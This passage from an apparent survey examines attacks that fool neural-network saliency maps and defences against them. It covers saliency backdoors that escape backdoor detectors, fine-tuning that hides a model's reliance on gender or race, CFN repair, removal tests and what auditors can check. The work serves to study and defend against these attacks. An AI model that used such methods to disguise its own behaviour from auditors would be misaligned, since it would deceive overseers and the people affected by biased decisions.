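The method takes only about as much computation as four forward passes, so running time is not the main limitation. In the medical tests, the certificates covered changes of up to 2.5% in each weight. Wicker and colleagues point out that beyond such a range, some classifier with a corrupted gradient will always exist. A dishonest supplier can change the weights by any amount before handing over the network. Proving that the map stays close to its current state then has little value, because the current map may already be false. Someone who holds the original weights can detect later changes more easily by comparing the two files.

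Two other results limit how much the map can change, but only for changes to the input. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only where the input crosses a kink, a point where a neuron switches on or off. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that the total change in the map is at most the number of kinks crossed times the product of the layers' weight norms. With three layers of norm 10, the map could change by up to 1,000 at every kink, which is too much to guarantee anything about a typical map. The limit does show why weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, should make maps more stable.

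*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats a map as a set of labels, one for each pixel. The method computes the labels on many noisy copies of the image and keeps the most common label for each pixel. With two labels, such as "important" and "unimportant", a label that appears with probability $p$ can't change as long as the change to the image has a Euclidean length below

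$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.15$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.19. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of this length moves each value by about an eighth of an intensity level. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed their attacks to move each value by up to eight levels, so a certificate of this size would not cover them.

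A guarantee for each pixel avoids one weakness of limits on the distance between maps, which is that an attacker could stay within the certified distance and still replace most of the pixels a user would look at. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two altered maps of the same image. The map closer to the original shared only 36% of its top 50 pixels with it, while the more distant map shared 92%.

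### Looking for signs of tampering

An auditor who can't trust the explanation might look for traces of the attack in the network itself. Small random noise can expose some adversarial examples, because a network's predictions are less stable for them than for natural images. Heo and colleagues added noise to the network's weights, but this did not reveal their attack, because the fooled ResNet50 lost accuracy in much the same way as the original.

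Fang and Choromanska report that four tools for finding ordinary backdoors also failed against their saliency backdoors. Neural cleanse searches for a small pattern that sends images of every class to the same wrong class, but the trigger in a saliency backdoor hardly changes the predictions. Activation clustering looks for training images whose internal activations don't fit their labels, but in a saliency backdoor the labels are correct. Image denoising tries to remove the trigger, which is difficult when the trigger is a photo filter that covers the whole picture.

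The fourth, fine-pruning, is the most relevant to a NeurIPS reviewer's question about whether further training on the original task would remove the 2019 attack. Fine-pruning normally deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then trains the network further on such images. Its failure against saliency backdoors suggests that further training may not be enough, but this evidence is limited because clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them provides little signal to change the network's response to the trigger. Location fooling affects the map of every image, and there seems to be no published test of whether further training on the labels alone would undo it.

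Only weight decay would shrink a function that all the class scores share, and it would do so slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.0001, a weight that nothing else affects shrinks by about 1% in 100,000 steps of plain gradient descent. Other parts of the attack may be less durable, because the weights that produce them also affect the predictions.

### Replacing the normalisation layers

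Kadir and colleagues found a repair that needs no training. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each feature map and then rescale it. If $Z$ is the input to such a layer, the output is

$$Z_{\text{out}} = \gamma\,\frac{Z - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance stored during training, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 networks before and after backdoor training. The attacks changed all the layers slightly. When $\gamma$ and $\beta$ could not change, the other weights changed more, which suggests that the attacks normally work partly through these two parameters.

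Their repair, channel-wise feature normalisation (CFN), standardises each feature map with the mean and variance of the current batch of images and leaves out $\gamma$ and $\beta$. For example, if an attack raises the scale of one feature map from 1 to 10 so that it dominates the explanation, CFN brings it back to the same scale as the others.

They tested CFN on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of traffic signs, against the three kinds of backdoor from Noppel and colleagues. They report that CFN lowered the attack success rate by about 99% and the error between the repaired and original maps by 91%. The success rate counts changed predictions, so the error is the relevant figure for saliency fooling. For the backdoor that changes only the map, CFN lowered the mean squared error of the gradient maps on triggered CIFAR-10 images from 0.13 to 0.03.

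These are strong results against an attacker who doesn't expect the repair. Kadir and colleagues replaced the layers after attacking the networks, but an attacker who knew about CFN could use it while training the false maps. They also found that networks designed without batch normalisation are open to the same attacks. CFN also makes each map depend on the batch, so an image's explanation can change with the other images processed alongside it.

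## Does a fooled saliency map misreport the model?

Most of the defences described so far are designed to restore the original network's map, on the assumption that it is the right one. That assumption makes sense only if the fooled network still reaches its predictions in the original way. Heo and colleagues tested this on one network by removing pixels and found that the fooled network largely did, so they call its map wrong.

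There are two objections to the claim that a fooled saliency map misreports the model. One is that the map is a correct gradient, and the mistake is treating a gradient as a reason. The other is that fine-tuning may have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new map could be partly true.

### A correct gradient and a wrong conclusion

A model attack leaves the explanation software unchanged, so the same formula produces the map before and after the attack. If the map shows a slope of 2, the slope is 2. But Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, pointed out that slopes don't strictly explain a decision. They show which changes would make an image look more or less like a car to the network, not which parts of the image are evidence for a car.

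In the earlier four-pixel example, adding the same shift to both class scores gives the fourth pixel 99% of the map. The map correctly shows that the scores now depend heavily on that pixel. But the pixel has no effect on the probabilities, so the map is misleading about why the network chose one class over the other.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a more general limit in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They consider the set of all possible models that give the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where complexity measures how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the gradient can change immediately away from that point.

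A limit on curvature changes this. Suppose a function has a slope of 2 at some point, and the slope changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance. After a step of length $t$, the function's value differs from the straight-line estimate by at most $ct^2/2$. With $c = 1$ and $t = 0.1$, the estimated rise is 0.2, with an error of at most 0.005. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such properties, or show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They give proofs for tabular data and leave images to future work.

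*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that explanations computed after the fact have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output. This is too strong for gradients, which follow from the network's weights by the chain rule. However, a single gradient doesn't guarantee how the network behaves on other inputs.

This criticism applies to unmanipulated maps as well as fooled ones, and it doesn't make fooling harmless. If the network still relies on the object, someone who sees a bright frame in the map and concludes that the network relies on the frame will usually be wrong, even if the map shows the gradient correctly. Finding out what the network uses takes an experiment.

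### Removing the pixels that a map ranks highest

Samek and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on what people expect a map to show. If a map identifies what matters to a network, destroying the highest-ranked parts of the image should lower the class score quickly. The test works as follows:

1. Divide the image into small squares and rank them by their importance on the map.
2. Replace the pixels in the top-ranked square with random values and record the new score.
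3. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones destroyed, until $L$ squares are gone.
4. Average the drops in the score over all the steps and all the images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $f$ is the score and the angle brackets mean the average over images. If three replacements lower a score from 10 to 6, then 4, then 3, the drops are 0, 4, 6 and 7, and the AOPC is 4.25. A replacement order that lowers the score to 9, then 8, then 7 has an AOPC of 1.5. Samek and colleagues used squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced 100 of them, about 16% of each image.

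Heo and colleagues applied the test to DenseNet121 before and after Top-k fooling of its Grad-CAM maps, using 10,000 validation images. For both networks, they removed pixels in three orders: the original map's, the fooled map's and a random one. The two networks had almost identical curves under the original map's order, and both had curves well below those for random removal under the fooled map's order.

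In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Heo and colleagues used this result to define a "wrong" map as one whose AOPC is lower than that of a random order. An advantage of this definition is that it depends on the network's behaviour, not on human expectations.

If the network still uses the original regions, the result should be below random, because Top-k fooling pushes those regions down the ranking. Suppose an image has 100 squares and only 10 of them matter. In the first 10 steps, the original order destroys all 10, and a random order destroys one on average. An order that places them last destroys none until step 91.

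This is good evidence that the attack changed the map much more than it changed the network's use of the image. But it covers one network, one penalty and one explanation method. Heo and colleagues published no such curves for Location or Active fooling.

### What the removal test can miss

A NeurIPS reviewer asked how anyone could know that the final representation contains no information from outside the highlighted area. The reviewer would have accepted the paper's argument for a network with an attention bottleneck that lets only highlighted information through, but the classifiers tested have no such bottleneck. The reviewer added that even a small amount of attention on the relevant parts might be enough.

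The removal test partly resolves this doubt by showing that the pixels in the original regions still matter, but it doesn't show which cells of the late layer carry the information. Each cell can draw on a large part of the image, so a cell near the edge could hold information about an object in the centre. A fooled Grad-CAM map might then correctly show which cells matter and become misleading only when someone enlarges it and lays it over the picture. Setting late-layer cells to zero, instead of replacing pixels, would test this.

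Removing pixels also creates images unlike any in the network's training data. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), which introduced FullGrad, reports that removing random pixels leaves many scattered artefacts that easily confuse a network. On a VGG-16 network, removing the most salient pixels according to several explanation methods changed the output about as much as removing random ones. Random removal can therefore be a demanding baseline, and a map that highlights one compact area may score below it partly because removing that area creates fewer artefacts. FullGrad's evaluation reduces the problem by removing the least important pixels first.

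Maps from a network that nobody has attacked can also fail the test. Samek and colleagues found that an unmodified scene classifier's input gradients did worse than a random order on photographs from a collection it wasn't trained on. On photographs from its training collection, the gradients did better than random, at least for the first removals. By Heo and colleagues' definition, the maps in the first case were wrong. Comparing the original and fooled networks is therefore more convincing than comparing against a random order.

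Redundant evidence causes another problem. For $\max(a,b)$ at $(1, 0.99)$, setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by only 0.01, and setting $b$ to zero doesn't change it. Removing one input at a time would suggest that neither matters much, yet setting both to zero reduces the output to zero.

One alternative is to remove the pixels and train a new network on the damaged images. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it can't show what the fooled network uses, because retraining replaces that network. It instead measures how much information the remaining pixels contain.

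### Did the developer hide the bias or fix it?

Researchers have also penalised a network's gradients on irrelevant inputs to make it stop using them, rather than to fool its saliency map. One NeurIPS reviewer raised such work by Ross and colleagues (2017) as a possible contradiction. Heo and colleagues replied that either outcome can occur, depending on the training objective and the model's capacity.

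This matters for their income example, in which a developer fine-tunes a model until its explanation no longer shows the importance of race and sex. The regulator can check accuracy on held-out data but relies on the explanation to check fairness. Without the original model or the training data, the regulator can't see what changed.

Another reviewer asked whether the developer might have fixed the model. Heo and colleagues answered that the bias obviously remained, but they inferred this from the removal test on DenseNet121, a different network with a different task and penalty. They don't report testing whether the income model still uses race or sex.

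For a linear model, the reviewer would be right. The gradient is the list of weights, so a model with a zero gradient for sex doesn't use sex. A nonlinear model can have a zero gradient and still use the feature. Code sex as 0 or 1 and let the output be

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(s-0.5)}}$$

The slope is about 0.0009 at both 0 and 1, yet the output rises from almost 0 to almost 1 between them. A gradient map would therefore assign almost no importance to sex, although it determines the outcome.

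Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, studied this kind of concealment more thoroughly. They fine-tuned networks on the loss

$$L' = L_C + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L_C}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

where $j$ is the sensitive feature and $\alpha = 3$. They tried ten combinations of data set and feature, such as gender and race in census records and age in credit records. The table shows how six explanation methods ranked gender in the census training data before and after the attack. Rank 0 is the most important feature and 13 the least important. The last column counts the people for whom gender was among the top five features, averaged over ten training runs.

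| Explanation method | Mean rank of gender, before and after | People with gender in the top five, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 6.6; 12.6 | 1,985; 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3; 11.5 | 4,485; 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.9; 11.4 | 4,511; 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5.6; 12.6 | 2,904; 0 |
| LIME | 4.4; 10.6 | 4,029; 29 |
| SHAP | 4.5; 12.0 | 3,821; 0.1 |

The attack used only the gradient of the loss, but gender almost disappeared from the top features for all six methods. An auditor who compared several of them would have found that they agreed.

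It is less certain that the networks still used gender as before. Dimanov and colleagues point out that the modified networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, and take this as evidence that the attack flattens the slopes without removing the feature's influence. This evidence is indirect because the modified networks started from weights trained with the feature.

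Other results suggest that the networks did change. Across the ten combinations, the modified network gave a different prediction for 7 to 19% of people in the test data, and accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. Integrated Gradients and SHAP compare a person with reference cases, so they should detect a hidden step between the genders whenever the reference case has the other gender. Yet gender fell as far in their rankings as in the plain gradient's, so the networks may really have become less dependent on gender. Switching each person's recorded gender and counting the changed predictions would measure the remaining dependence, but Dimanov and colleagues don't report such a count.

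The attack had no consistent effect on fairness, measured directly by comparing men and women, or other groups, on the share who get the good outcome, the share of deserving people who get it, and the accuracy of the predictions. Some models became less fair, some became fairer and others hardly changed, although the explanations gave the sensitive feature little importance in every case.

Even a truthful explanation doesn't prove that a model is fair. Dimanov and colleagues give an example in which a model ignores gender and uses one other feature. It gives the good outcome to both men who deserve it but not to the one woman who does. A map that gave gender zero importance would be correct, even though the model treats men and women differently. In census data, a model can also infer gender from a record that lists someone as a husband or wife.

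### When the explainer and the audience have opposed interests

Some laws require explanations from people who may want to hide something. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that such requirements could become a formality, because the law doesn't define what counts as an adequate explanation of a neural network.

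Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as an applicant contesting a refused loan. They argue that explanations computed after a decision can't serve their purpose in adversarial settings. In the loan example, the bank has no incentive to provide an explanation that helps the applicant.

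The bank doesn't even need a fooling attack. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose a convenient explanation from many plausible ones. It can choose the explanation method and its settings, the model and the reference data. They demonstrate this on small data sets:

- For German credit applicants, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations per person. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income.
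- On diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions but could give different SHAP explanations for a patient on whom they agreed.
- On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of a model trained on random labels.

The choice of reference data can hide a bias completely. If a bank computes SHAP scores for women using only other women as reference cases, gender never varies, so its score is exactly zero even if the model refuses every woman. The calculation is correct, and no one has altered the model or the method.

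Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning, as human experts' explanations often are. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. This supports the use of maps in medicine but hardly contradicts Bordt and colleagues, who accept that explanations can help when everyone shares a goal. The benefit also depends on the system's supplier being honest.

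A participant in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under EU data protection law, said that a simple, well-framed explanation could resolve conflicts of interest. This is an opinion about how people would respond, and the study doesn't test whether such an explanation would be true.

Yadav (2022), in *XAudit*, gives a stronger reply by showing that counterfactual explanations can greatly help an auditor. For a linear classifier, the nearest input with a different decision always lies in the direction of the weights. One correct counterfactual therefore reveals all the weights up to a common factor, including whether the weight for gender is zero. But this check would fail on the disguised loan model, because the nearest approved applicant differs from the rejected one almost only in income and taxes. The auditor would have to require a counterfactual that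 obeys the tax rule.

Bordt and colleagues therefore make a stronger case against treating an interested party's explanation as proof than against using explanations that give an auditor something to test. They reply that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and examine the decisions directly.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor who can only submit queries can still test whether a model uses a sensitive feature directly. The simplest way is to change that feature, keep everything else fixed and see whether the decision changes. If the decision would change for 3% of people, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of including none of them. The auditor can also compare approval rates between groups in an independent data set, which can reveal bias through other features. Neither test uses an explanation, so fooled maps can't affect the result.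 A system built to recognise unrealistic records could evade the first test, for example by detecting a record that lists a woman as a husband.

Checking the explanation by estimating the gradient through queries is less useful, because a fooled gradient map is the true gradient of the fooled network and would pass. If the system returns numerical scores, two queries per feature are enough for the estimate, which means 28 for a record with 14 features and about 300,000 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. A removal test is more informative. Heo and colleagues suggest comparing the supplied map's AOPC with that of a black-box explanation method, which needs no access to the weights.

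Auditing is much harder if the auditor can't choose the queries. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations. It treats each explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within a region around one case. To test the rule, the auditor needs other cases in the same region. If the region covers half the range of each of 20 independent, evenly spread features, it contains about one case in a million. Customers who pool their explanations would therefore rarely have enough data. An auditor who can choose inputs inside the region doesn't have this problem.

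An auditor with access to the training data can look for features that stand in for race or sex, and can choose suitable reference cases. The auditor can also train a comparison model. A difference between its map and the audited model's would not prove tampering, because untampered models with similar accuracy often have different maps.

An auditor with the weights and the code can compute new explanations, look for extra components, and remove cells in the late layers to see which matter. Bordt and colleagues agree that this would expose a manipulated explanation algorithm. But it would not show whether the developer chose an architecture or training setting because it produced convenient explanations, since there is no uniquely correct choice to compare it with. They recommend that the auditor test the model's decisions even when the auditor has full access.
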